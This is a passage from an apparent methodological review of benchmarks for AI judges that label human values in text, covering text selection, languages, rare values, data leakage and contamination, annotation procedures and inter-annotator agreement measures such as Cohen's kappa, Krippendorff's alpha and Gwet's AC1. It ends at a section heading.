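Benchmarks for judges of models' values should include texts that models wrote, since judges agree with people less on these than on human writing. The argument dataset contains only human writing. Only 18 of its arguments, about 0.2%, express no value, because people who argue in public nearly always appeal to something they consider good. The dataset tests whether a judge can tell values apart, but it barely tests whether a judge can recognize that a text expresses no value. A chatbot's instructions for resetting a router would test that better.

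ValEval contains model-written answers, most of them to hostile questions. These questions are useful because they force a model to choose between helping and refusing, and a refusal usually expresses a value clearly. But if most answers that begin with "As a language model, I cannot" adhere to security or conformity, a fine-tuned judge can learn to rely on the opening words. This will not help it judge answers to ordinary questions, such as whether to lend money to a brother, where a model may weigh benevolence against security without refusing.

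*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect more ordinary requests. The benchmark tests reward models, which are judges of answer quality. About 70% of its prompts come from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations that the users had agreed to share. The researchers used automatic classifiers to sort the prompts by topic, checked them by hand and kept 1,865 of about 3,000. They then paired the prompts with answers from 20 models so that no single model's style dominated. A benchmark for value judges could use the same procedure, with an added check that enough of the requests allow answers that express values.

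Text length also matters. Chen and colleagues count an average of 109 words in ValEval's texts for Schwartz's values, while the arguments of Mirzakhmedova and colleagues have about 30. Yao and colleagues also removed very long and very short texts. Scores on these texts are therefore weak evidence of how a judge handles an answer of several pages, which may express different values in different places.

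### Languages

Most benchmark texts are in English, either originally or in translation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ValEval may be biased towards the concerns of English-speaking countries. Translation makes it possible to include other cultures but can change the evidence for a value. For example, a polite form of address that signals conformity in the original may disappear in English.

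Kiesel and colleagues gave competitors both the original texts in nine languages and automatic English translations. The two best teams used the originals. This suggests that translation loses something, though the teams' models also differed in other ways.

Comparing scores between languages is harder. In *ValuesML*, 30% of the French sentences express a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew texts may express values more often, but a separate team labelled each language, and the organisers' slides, Touché's *Argumentation Systems* (2024), list differences between these teams among the dataset's challenges. If a judge does worse in French than in Hebrew, the cause may be the language, the choice of articles or the annotators. Builders could separate these causes by having two teams label the same translated texts.

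### Common and rare values

Some values appear far more often than others in ordinary text. In *ValuesML*, 8.6% of the sentences express societal security and 0.2% express humility. The test set contains a fifth of the 74,231 sentences, so only about 30 test sentences express humility, too few to measure a judge's performance on it precisely. The training set has about 90, and most of the fine-tuned judges in the competition never identified humility correctly. One team left humility out of its training. GPT-4o, which was given only definitions, had the best result on humility, but its F1 score was just 0.15.

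Builders can instead collect equal numbers of each label. Yao and colleagues aimed for 100 training items for every combination of value and label. This gives 2,800 items for the 14 risks with two labels each, and 1,500 for the five foundations with three. Schwartz's ten values, also with three, should have had 3,000, but the set has only 2,463, presumably because some combinations were too rare in the source. The original test set, however, is a random sample of 1,000 items from the source.

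A balanced test set measures performance on rare values more precisely, but it can make a judge look far more useful than it is. Suppose a judge finds humility in 90% of the sentences that express it and wrongly finds it in 10% of those that don't.

| | Balanced test set | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with humility | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences without humility | 100 | 9,980 |
| Correct humility labels | 90 | 18 |
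| Mistaken humility labels | 10 | 998 |
| Share of humility labels that are correct | 90% | under 2% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but at the natural frequency almost every humility label it assigns is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a judge that never finds humility would be right 99.8% of the time. Builders who balance a test set should also publish the natural frequencies, so that users can estimate how well a judge will do on ordinary text.

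Finding enough examples of a rare value takes a lot of work. If 0.2% of sentences express humility, annotators would have to read about 50,000 sentences to find 100 that do. Searching for words such as "humble" and "modest" would be much faster, but it would mostly produce sentences that name the value, which are the easiest for a judge to label. A benchmark builder could combine a broad search with a random sample and report the scores for each separately.

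### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a judge has access to information about the test items before the test, so its score partly reflects memory. The rule about shared conclusions prevents one kind of leakage. *ValuesML* prevents a similar kind by keeping all the sentences of an article or manifesto in the same set, since neighbouring sentences often share a topic and a value. In the competition based on the argument dataset, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also kept the test labels secret until the end so that competitors could not adjust their judges to them.

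Reusing old datasets can reintroduce leakage. ValEval takes its Schwartz items from Value FULCRA, and Yao and colleagues also test the FULCRA judge, which was trained on that dataset. Unless the shared texts were removed first, the judge's training data may include some of the test items. Its score on the original test set would then be too high compared with other judges' scores.

Yao and colleagues used Mistral-Large to write the perturbed texts because they were going to test GPT-4, which might have had an advantage in reading its own phrasing. Later research supports this caution. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself, from a model it was built from or that was built from it, or from another model in the same family. The study concerns judgements of quality, so the effect on value labels may be smaller or absent.

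However, the precaution protects only the comparison with GPT-4. Yao and colleagues also tested fine-tuned versions of Mistral-Large and the smaller Mistral-7B, which may have had the advantage on the perturbed texts that the precaution removed for GPT-4. When a comparison includes more than a dozen judges, it is hard to find a model to write the texts that is unrelated to all of them. Benchmark builders could have several models from different families write the texts and check whether each judge does better on texts from its own family.

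### Benchmarks in the training data of language models

The text used to train a language model may include the benchmark itself, a form of leakage called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its items, or training exercises that resemble those items. Some may also include test items on purpose to get a higher score. Paraphrases and translations count as contamination too, and a search for exact copies can miss them.

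When testing a value judge, it matters whether the model's training data included only the texts or also their labels. Many models have probably been trained on the news articles and manifestos in *ValuesML*, but those texts don't show which values the annotators found. A model trained on the published label file could repeat the labels without judging the texts. Both ValEval and the argument dataset are freely available online with their labels.

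*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for such repetition in four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval items and none from OpenBookQA.

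The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction may penalize a model for leaked items it would have solved anyway, and it misses items that a model memorized only approximately.

None of the 20 benchmarks tests value judges, so these figures don't show how contaminated ValEval is. But developers often fine-tune judges from public base models, and a judge can inherit whatever its base model has memorized. The results of comparing fine-tuned judges could therefore depend on which base models had the test in their training data.

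Benchmarks for other kinds of judge provide less direct evidence. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark from mostly unpublished prompts, which they checked for overlap with 20 widely used tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. Contamination may explain some of this gap, but the new benchmark also has harder tasks, and judges usually have to pick the best of four answers instead of two, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

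A model can also use outside knowledge to label a text it has never seen. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that models sometimes used outside knowledge about a famous name to label facts such as a person's occupation, even though the text gave no evidence. Masking the names stopped these errors, as did a one-sentence reminder that other people may have the same name. A value judge could similarly label a politician's reputation instead of the words of a speech. Builders who use news or political texts could include some items twice, with and without names, and see whether the labels change.

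*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes several defences against contamination. Builders can avoid posting a benchmark as plain text, or add a unique string of characters that lets developers filter the benchmark out of training data and lets others check whether a model has memorized it. They can also write several acceptable answers to a question and choose one as the reference. If three answers are equally good and the choice is random, a judge that has not seen the benchmark should match the reference about a third of the time. A much higher score suggests that it has seen the answers. This last method suits texts that support several values equally well, but those items no longer show how good the judge is.

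Another check for memorization is to change a text so that its correct label reverses, as ValEval does. A judge that has memorized the original may give the altered text the old label. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar problem with coding agents, in which the model Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule from a well-known test after researchers had changed the task to contradict it. The alterations have to be new, though, because ValEval's altered texts have been public since 2024 and current models may have memorized them too.

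## How people label values in text

After choosing the texts, benchmark builders need people to label them. A reference label should depend on the text and the definition of the value, and as little as possible on who read the text or how a website presented the question. The argument dataset, ValEval and ValuesML address this problem in different ways.

| | Argument dataset | ValEval | ValuesML |
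|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | crowdworkers | people with degrees in psychology or related social sciences | 66 people with research experience on values, in nine language teams |
| Preparation | written instructions | definitions and their own reading | a guide, exercises, a practice text and regular meetings |
| Task | answer 54 yes/no questions about an argument | choose a label for one text and one value | highlight passages and label them with any of 19 values |
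| Annotators per text or item | three | three | usually two |
| Final label | weighted vote, with expert review of some arguments | majority vote | a curator settles disagreements |

### Guidelines

A definition leaves many cases open. An annotator who knows Schwartz's definition of achievement still has to decide whether a company's record profits count. For ValEval, Yao and colleagues gave annotators the definitions and asked them to study each value using papers, web pages and textbooks. This should prevent crude misunderstandings, but two annotators who consult different textbooks may consistently settle the same kind of borderline case differently.

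The ValuesML teams worked from a shared guide, which Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues (2024) later published as *Values in News and Political Manifestos*. Throughout the year of labelling, the team leaders entered difficult cases in a shared spreadsheet, discussed them with the coordinators every week and added the decisions to the guide. This makes later labels more consistent, but annotators labelled the first texts using an earlier version.

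Some annotation rules also affect the results researchers later get from the labels. ValuesML annotators had to prefer the value a passage expresses most directly, pick one dominant value in ambiguous cases, and favour "attained" over "constrained" when the text left this unclear. Scharfbillig and colleagues (2026) report that these annotators marked values as attained more often than as constrained, except for security, and note that this fits the guidelines. The rules also partly explain why few sentences have several values. Researchers therefore cannot treat either pattern as purely a fact about political language.

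### Training and qualification

ValuesML gave its annotators the most thorough training. They first studied the guide and then practised with flashcards, each showing a sentence and a few candidate values. The cards had four levels of difficulty. The coordinators discussed them with the team leaders and revised or dropped sentences they could not agree on. This is sensible for teaching, though it may lead annotators to expect a clear answer where there isn't one. There were 238 cards in English, 198 in Italian and 63 in French, so six of the nine teams had none in their own language. Finally, all annotators labelled the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 address on the state of the European Union, and compared their labels within each team.

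About four months into the project, the coordinators measured agreement to see where annotators needed more training. Agreement within each team then stayed roughly the same until the end. The regular meetings may have kept agreement from falling, but they don't seem to have raised it much.

To label the argument dataset, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reused the procedure from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) and brought back 13 of that project's 27 crowdworkers. Returning annotators make the old and new labels more comparable, but they also carry over any mistaken labeling habits.

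Yao and colleagues required ValEval's annotators to have a degree. A degree is indirect evidence of skill, because someone can graduate in psychology without studying Schwartz's theory. A short test on items with carefully checked labels would measure skill more directly, and builders could repeat it during the project to find annotators who have become tired or careless.

### The interface and the context

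An interface can make annotators consider every value or leave them to notice the values themselves. The 54 questions in the argument dataset keep annotators from forgetting a value such as privacy. But most of the answers are "no", and after dozens of questions an annotator may stop thinking about each one. ValEval's interface shows one value at a time, which is less tiring, but someone who has just read the definition of power may be more likely to find power in a text that barely touches on it.

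ValuesML annotators highlighted passages in a program called INCEpTION and chose the values themselves. The highlights show which words a label rests on, so a curator can check it. However, annotators can easily overlook a value that nobody has asked them about. The label can also depend on which passage they highlight. One text says that a US waiver for school bus drivers will put more qualified drivers behind the wheel and get children to school safely. One annotator highlighted only that claim and chose universalism. Another began the highlight earlier, with a mention of tests critical to safety, and chose societal security.

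ValuesML annotators also saw more context than many judges do. They read whole articles, but the dataset has one row per sentence, and a label for a passage is repeated for each of its sentences. Suppose an article describes a fatal fire and continues, "This must never happen again." An annotator who has read about the fire can label the quoted sentence with security, but a judge given only that sentence lacks this information. *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge that won the ValuesML competition, which also received the two preceding sentences and their value labels. A fair benchmark should give every judge the context that the annotators had, or report scores with and without it.

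### How many annotators, and who decides

Several annotators can correct each other's slips. Suppose each annotator has a probability *p* of deciding correctly whether a value is present, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three annotators is then right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right.

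| One annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Adding annotators helps a good deal when each is fairly reliable, but it makes the result worse when most people miss a subtle value, as in the last row. The calculation assumes independent mistakes, so it overestimates the panel's accuracy if all the annotators have misunderstood the definition in the same way.

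ValEval uses the majority label from three annotators. This protects against one person's carelessness or odd reading, but not against a misconception that graduates of similar courses share. The three annotators can also choose three different labels, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for that case.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues combined the crowdworkers' answers with MACE, a program that estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives reliable annotators more weight. This reduces the influence of people who click at random, but it can also reduce the influence of a careful annotator who often notices what others miss. One of the researchers, an expert on values, then reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers disagreed. These came from the two most difficult sources, the Nahj al-Balagha and *The New York Times*, or were cases where MACE had low confidence.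 The review could correct uncertain labels, but it made them depend on a single expert. In the other sources, it could not correct a mistake that all three crowdworkers had made, because unanimous answers would not have triggered a review.

In ValuesML, a label became final automatically if the annotators highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels. If no annotator highlighted a passage, it counted as expressing no value. In all other cases, one of 21 curators consulted the guide and earlier decisions, then chose a label, adjusted the passage's boundaries or discarded the annotation. Fifteen of the curators also worked as annotators, but they never curated their own labels.

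Curation corrects labels that break a written rule better than voting does, because a curator can side with a minority. It still misses errors that two annotators share after the same training, and Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour the curators' own interpretations. Two experts labelled 82% of the texts, but only one labelled another 12%, so no second annotator could catch what that person overlooked.

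### Differences between the language teams

Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement before curation with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They calculated it for the 19 refined values and again after merging these into Schwartz's ten.

| Team | Annotators | Texts | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 328 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
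| French | 6 | 219 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 276 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 250 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 260 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 323 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 323 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 408 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 261 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 2,648 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

A common minimum for alpha is 0.667. Only the Greek and French teams reached it for the ten values, and only the Greek team reached it for all 19. These alphas cover only pairs of highlights that shared at least half their words, so they measure how well experts agreed on which value a passage expresses, but not how often one expert saw a value where another saw none. They are not comparable with the argument dataset's alpha of 0.41, because that dataset's crowdworkers had to answer for every value, including absent ones.

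The reasons the teams differed so much are unclear. Flashcards in their own languages may have helped the French and Italian teams, but the English team had the most cards and nearly the lowest agreement. The French team found values in only 30% of sentences, so it may have marked only the clearest cases. But the English team also assigned few labels. Legkas and colleagues count 2,590 for English and 4,992 for Hebrew, although there are far more English texts.

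Each curator worked within one language, so curation could leave a team's labelling habits uncorrected. To find these habits, the coordinators compared English translations of highlighted passages, grouped similar ones and asked the team leaders to discuss groups with conflicting labels. In one group, the German team had applied the label "tolerance" to Turkey's wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian leaders together, while the Greek team had applied "interpersonal conformity" to an American appeal to Turkey to reduce tensions. Both passages are about calming a conflict, but they differ enough that either label could be right. The discussions did not change the number of annotations, so they cannot have removed the differences in how often teams found values.

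These differences also affect the judges. Legkas and colleagues attribute the uneven labels partly to "varying annotation styles" and gave their judge a separate set of final layers for each language. Such a judge can improve its score by learning that the Hebrew team assigned labels more freely than the French team. This helps in the competition but would distort a comparison of the values in Israeli and French newspapers.

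### Experts, crowdworkers and communities

The best evidence for using people with relevant training comes from ValEval. Yao and colleagues gave three crowdworkers the same guidelines and interface as the graduates. For Schwartz's values, the crowdworkers' combined answers matched 60% of the graduates' labels on the original test items, compared with 89% on the plainer texts from another source. Background seems to matter most for texts that express values less obviously. However, the graduates' labels served as the answer key, so the comparison could not show whether the crowdworkers were right when the two groups disagreed. Settling that would require a separate panel to judge the disputed items without knowing who had chosen which label.

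Experts also agree with each other somewhat more than non-experts do. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' alpha was about 0.10 to 0.11 higher. They call this advantage modest and give more weight to experts' closer adherence to the theory. "Expert" is a broad term here, as the ValuesML project page lists research assistants and students among the participants.

Experts who know Schwartz's theory may hesitate to label a sentence with values that the theory treats as opposed. Scharfbillig and colleagues checked which values occurred together in a sentence and found that the pattern largely fitted Schwartz's circle. Stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, occurred together 1.42 times as often as expected by chance, while stimulation and conformity did so only 0.27 times as often. This may show that the labels are valid, but it may also reflect the experts'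 hesitation. Tradition and hedonism, however, occurred together 2.41 times as often as expected, apparently because of texts about festivals and national celebrations. This is some evidence against hesitation, because the experts were willing to depart from the theory when a text called for it.

Annotators need to know what an action means in a particular community, which neither theory nor general education teaches them. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the UK thought of recycling. An annotator who doesn't know such associations may miss the value. The argument dataset, which Western crowdworkers labelled, may contain an example. In the final labels, 10% of the arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha are labelled with religious faith and none with respect for tradition. Muslim readers might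 have found both more often. But the dataset's builders had rewritten many passages as short arguments, which may have removed the religious content. Only a second round of labelling, by Muslim readers, could settle the question.

Even annotators from the community can't speak for everyone in it. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, participants ranked the values at stake in a question and wrote a suitable response, first from the perspective of their community and then from their own. Benchmark builders could adapt this by asking annotators which values they see in a text and which ones they think most people around them would see.

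The right choice of annotators depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Trained experts are better if the labels must follow Schwartz's definitions closely. If a researcher wants to know which values users will find in a chatbot's answers, the users' own readings matter more, even where an expert would call them mistaken. For texts from an unfamiliar culture, benchmark builders could train community members in the definitions and have outside experts label a sample independently. Disagreements would then show where the experts lack local knowledge and where the community members have misunderstood a definition.

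### Annotators' own values

Annotators may notice the values they care about more readily than other values. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) discuss an argument from the argument dataset that favours a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator chose universalism, and another chose achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that the first was thinking of equal opportunities and the second of effective government. That is plausible, but the labels alone can't show what the annotators were thinking or whether their own priorities played a part.

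To find out whether annotators' own values affect their labels, researchers have to measure those values too. Scharfbillig and colleagues did so and found only weak and unsystematic links between the experts' priorities and their labels. This is reassuring for ValuesML, though it may not apply to crowdworkers, who have less training in relying on the words of the text. Comparing annotators also can't detect a bias that nearly all of them share. For example, if almost all the experts valued tolerance highly, they might all find it too often.

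Other background characteristics have shown little effect so far. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), which introduced the ValuePrism dataset, examined whether people agreed with the values listed for a situation and thought anything was missing. It tested both answers against eight characteristics, including age, religion and political orientation. Two of the 16 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one. Those two were for gender and sexual orientation, both on whether something was missing. But agreeing with a list is easier than finding values in a text unaided, so background could matter more for labelling.

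Researchers can measure annotators' values quickly. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), participants took 20 minutes to answer a 21-item value questionnaire and judge 25 items from online discussions. They gave their own opinions rather than value labels, but the same design would work for labelling. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) instead tries to predict the values a reader sees in a text from the reader's labels for its sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues collected no personal information about their crowdworkers, which protected the workers' privacy but left no way to test whether the workers' values influenced the labels. An anonymous questionnaire linked only to a worker number would be a reasonable compromise.

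### Pay and documentation

Pay can affect how carefully annotators read. Yao and colleagues paid ValEval's annotators $7.50 an hour, which they describe as well above the local minimum wage, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues paid more than the US minimum wage. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush that comes with payment per item. For one evaluation, *Value Kaleidoscope* paid $842.40 for about 38,000 annotations, or roughly two cents each. At that rate, an annotator would have to make a judgement every eight seconds to earn $10 an hour. Eight seconds may be enough to check a suggested value, but it is hardly enough to find the values in a long answer. The ValuesML paper lists its annotators as co-authors.

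Good documentation lets others check how much the procedure influenced the labels. The ValuesML team published its guide and training materials, and the code of the interface for the argument dataset is public. For each label, users also need to know how many people read the text, which version of the guide those people used and whether a curator changed the result. Users could then leave out texts with a single annotator and see whether a judge's score changes, or check whether the judge's apparent errors are mostly on items that annotators disagreed on.

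## Measuring agreement between annotators

When several people have labelled the same items, benchmark builders can measure how often their labels match. Frequent mismatches may come from vague instructions, careless reading or ambiguous texts. The agreement rate also depends on how many labels the annotators could choose from and how common each label was, so 85% agreement can be good on one task and poor on another.

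### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between two annotators is the share of items to which both gave the same label. With three or more annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match, counted across all items. If three people label a text "adhere to", "adhere to" and "unrelated to", one of the three pairs matches, so raw agreement on that text is 1/3.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 answers expresses the value of security. They would sometimes choose the same label even if neither of them read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement when two annotators label the same items.

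| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: absent | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two agree on 40 + 45 = 85 answers, so raw agreement *P*ₒ is 0.85. To find the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, imagine that both keep using each label as often as before but assign the labels at random. A says "present" half the time and B 45% of the time, so both say "present" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. Both say "absent" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Together this gives *P*ₑ = 0.50, and

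kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it.

### More annotators and missing labels

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per item. *P*ₒ is the raw agreement over all pairs. For the chance term, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels. If a share *p*ⱼ of all labels are of type *j*, two labels drawn at random from the pool are both of type *j* with probability *p*ⱼ², so

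*P*ₑ = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ², for *k* types of label.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. If every mismatch counts as 1 and no labels are missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa. The small difference arises because Krippendorff draws the two random labels without putting the first one back. Alpha also works when some annotators skipped some items, because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist. An item with a single label has no pairs and drops out.

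For two annotators with complete labels, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa only if both use each label equally often, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the two as equivalent. Suppose that one annotator finds security in 70 of 100 texts, the other finds it in 40, and they agree on 60 texts. Cohen's kappa is 0.26, but Fleiss's kappa is 0.19 and alpha is 0.20. Cohen's kappa is higher because it estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, which gives a lower estimate here than pooling them, as the other two measures do. Reference labels should not depend on who read the text, so the pooled measures are the safer choice.

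### Ordered labels and several values per text

Weighted kappa, for two annotators, and alpha, for any number, can count larger disagreements more heavily. This is useful on a five-point scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", where two annotators who are one step apart nearly agree. With squared differences, a gap of one step counts as 1 and a gap of four steps as 16. The three *CLAVE* labels do not form such a scale, because "unrelated to" is not a midpoint between support and opposition. Weights suit judgements of whether a text supports or opposes a value, once the annotators agree that the value is present.

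When a text can express several values, the agreement score depends on how partial overlap is counted. Suppose one annotator finds benevolence and conformity in a text and another finds only benevolence. If only identical sets count as agreement, they score 0. On the Jaccard index, which divides the number of values both found by the number either found, they score 0.5. If each of Schwartz's ten values counts as a separate yes/no decision, they agree on nine and score 0.9. With the 54 values in the argument dataset, this last method would give the same two annotations 0.98.

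The last method gives a higher score when annotators agree that a value is absent. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, argue that this is reasonable only if the annotators considered every label. Agreement that a value is absent is therefore more meaningful in the argument dataset, where annotators answered a question about each value, than in ValuesML, where they highlighted passages freely.

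| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, one label per item | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more annotators, the same number for every item | Fleiss's kappa |
| Missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered labels | weighted kappa for two annotators, otherwise alpha with weights |
| Several values per text, each one considered | a yes/no kappa or alpha for every value |
| Several values per text, chosen freely | alpha with a measure of overlap such as the Jaccard index |

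### Rare values

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose that the same two annotators look for tradition, which is rarer than security.

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: absent | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They again agree on 85 texts, but *P*ₑ is now 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78, so kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low kappa is informative here, because at least one annotator found tradition in 20 texts and both found it in only five. The 85% would mislead anyone who wants to know which texts express tradition.

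Kappa also falls as a value becomes rarer, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose each annotator makes the wrong yes/no decision on a random 10% of texts. Raw agreement is then 82% however common the value is. Kappa is 0.64 if the value occurs in half the texts, 0.53 if it occurs in a fifth and 0.12 if it occurs in 2%. A low kappa for a rare value may therefore reflect its rarity as much as any confusion over its definition.

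### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For yes/no labels, where *p* is the average share of "present" labels,

*P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This term peaks at one half when the two labels are equally common and shrinks as one becomes rare. Kappa's chance term can approach 1, but Gwet argued that chance agreement should never exceed one half. In the two examples above, AC1 is 0.70 for security and 0.81 for tradition.

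AC1 generally stays close to raw agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both measures to psychiatric diagnoses. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* likewise reports that kappa drops noticeably once one label exceeds about 60% of the total, while AC1 hardly changes.

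Staying close to raw agreement can be a disadvantage, because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the texts and said "present" at random 20% of the time. Fleiss's kappa was about zero, which is correct for guessing, but AC1 was 0.53. AC1 also rises when a value list contains entries that nobody uses. In a small example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked sentences for 31 types of bias and never used 20 of them. Removing those 20 lowered AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and left kappa at 0.23.

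AC1 is therefore useful alongside kappa, but not as a replacement for it. If the two differ widely, one label is probably much more common than the others, and readers should check the label counts. Benchmark builders should also choose their main measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever score is higher.

### ValEval's agreement figures

Yao and colleagues report an "average agreement" among ValEval's three annotators of 87.7% for social risks, 85.0% for Schwartz's values and 72.6% for the moral foundations. They do not correct for chance or say how they calculated the average. The kappa estimates in this table assume that the figures are raw agreement between pairs of annotators. They also assume one of two sets of label frequencies. In the first, all labels are equally common, and in the second, one label accounts for 80% and the others share the rest equally.

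| Value system | Possible labels | Raw agreement | Kappa, equal labels | Kappa, one label at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social risks | 2 | 87.7% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 3 | 85.0% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Five moral foundations | 3 | 72.6% | 0.59 | 0.19 |

For Schwartz's values, three equally frequent labels give *P*ₑ = 1/3 and kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. With a split of 80%, 10% and 10%, *P*ₑ is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and kappa is 0.19 / 0.34, or about 0.56. The same change lowers agreement on the moral foundations from fair to little more than chance. It also reverses the order of the first two rows. With equally frequent labels, kappa is slightly higher for Schwartz's values than for social risks, although raw agreement is lower.

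Equally frequent labels are the better guess for ValEval's balanced training items, but the labels of the randomly sampled test items may be much less even. Users could narrow the range by counting the final labels in the published files, since each label should be roughly as frequent there as among the annotators' own labels.

"Average agreement" could also mean the average share of annotators who chose the majority label. If so, and if no item received three different labels, 85.0% would correspond to only 70% agreement between pairs of annotators, and the two kappas for Schwartz's values would be 0.55 and 0.12. Yao and colleagues argue that their labels are sound because their scores are much higher than those for ValueNet, an earlier dataset of value labels. That comparison is weak evidence unless the agreement expected by chance is known for both datasets.

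### Two results that reverse

Two human checks from 2026 show how much the chance term can matter. For *STONIC*, three people labelled 200 of the models' free answers. They marked each of Schwartz's ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction, which gave 2,000 answer-value pairs. For the Russian benchmark, two of 12 annotators labelled each text. The chance figures in the table follow from the published agreement and kappa.

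| | STONIC, presence | Russian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's choice | present or absent, for each value | one of ten values |
| Raw agreement | 73.8% | 62.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 55% | 10% |
| Kappa | 0.415 | 0.582 |

Raw agreement is higher for *STONIC*, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher for the Russian texts. Two people who choose at random between "present" and "absent" will agree at least half the time, but only a tenth of the time if they choose among ten equally common values. The *STONIC* annotators disagreed on 26% of pairs, which is 58% of the 45% expected by chance. In the Russian benchmark, annotators disagreed on 38%, which is 42% of the 90% expected by chance.

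The Russian labels are not necessarily better in general. Their ten values are balanced, which keeps the agreement expected by chance low, and two models had already agreed on every text. The *STONIC* annotators, by contrast, had to find every value in an answer, including minor ones.

The *STONIC* figures also show that annotators disagreed mostly about whether a value was present, and much less about its direction. A chance agreement of 55% means that they marked values as present either about a third of the time or about two thirds. A third is more plausible, since it comes to three or four values per answer instead of six or seven. At that rate, when one annotator found a value, another found it only about 61% of the time. When Chetvergov and colleagues counted all four labels separately, raw agreement fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, and kappa from 0.415 to 0.403. Two annotators who both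 found a value therefore gave it the same direction about 90% of the time. Builders who want better labels for texts like these should work first on the rules for when a value counts as present.

### Fixed cut-offs

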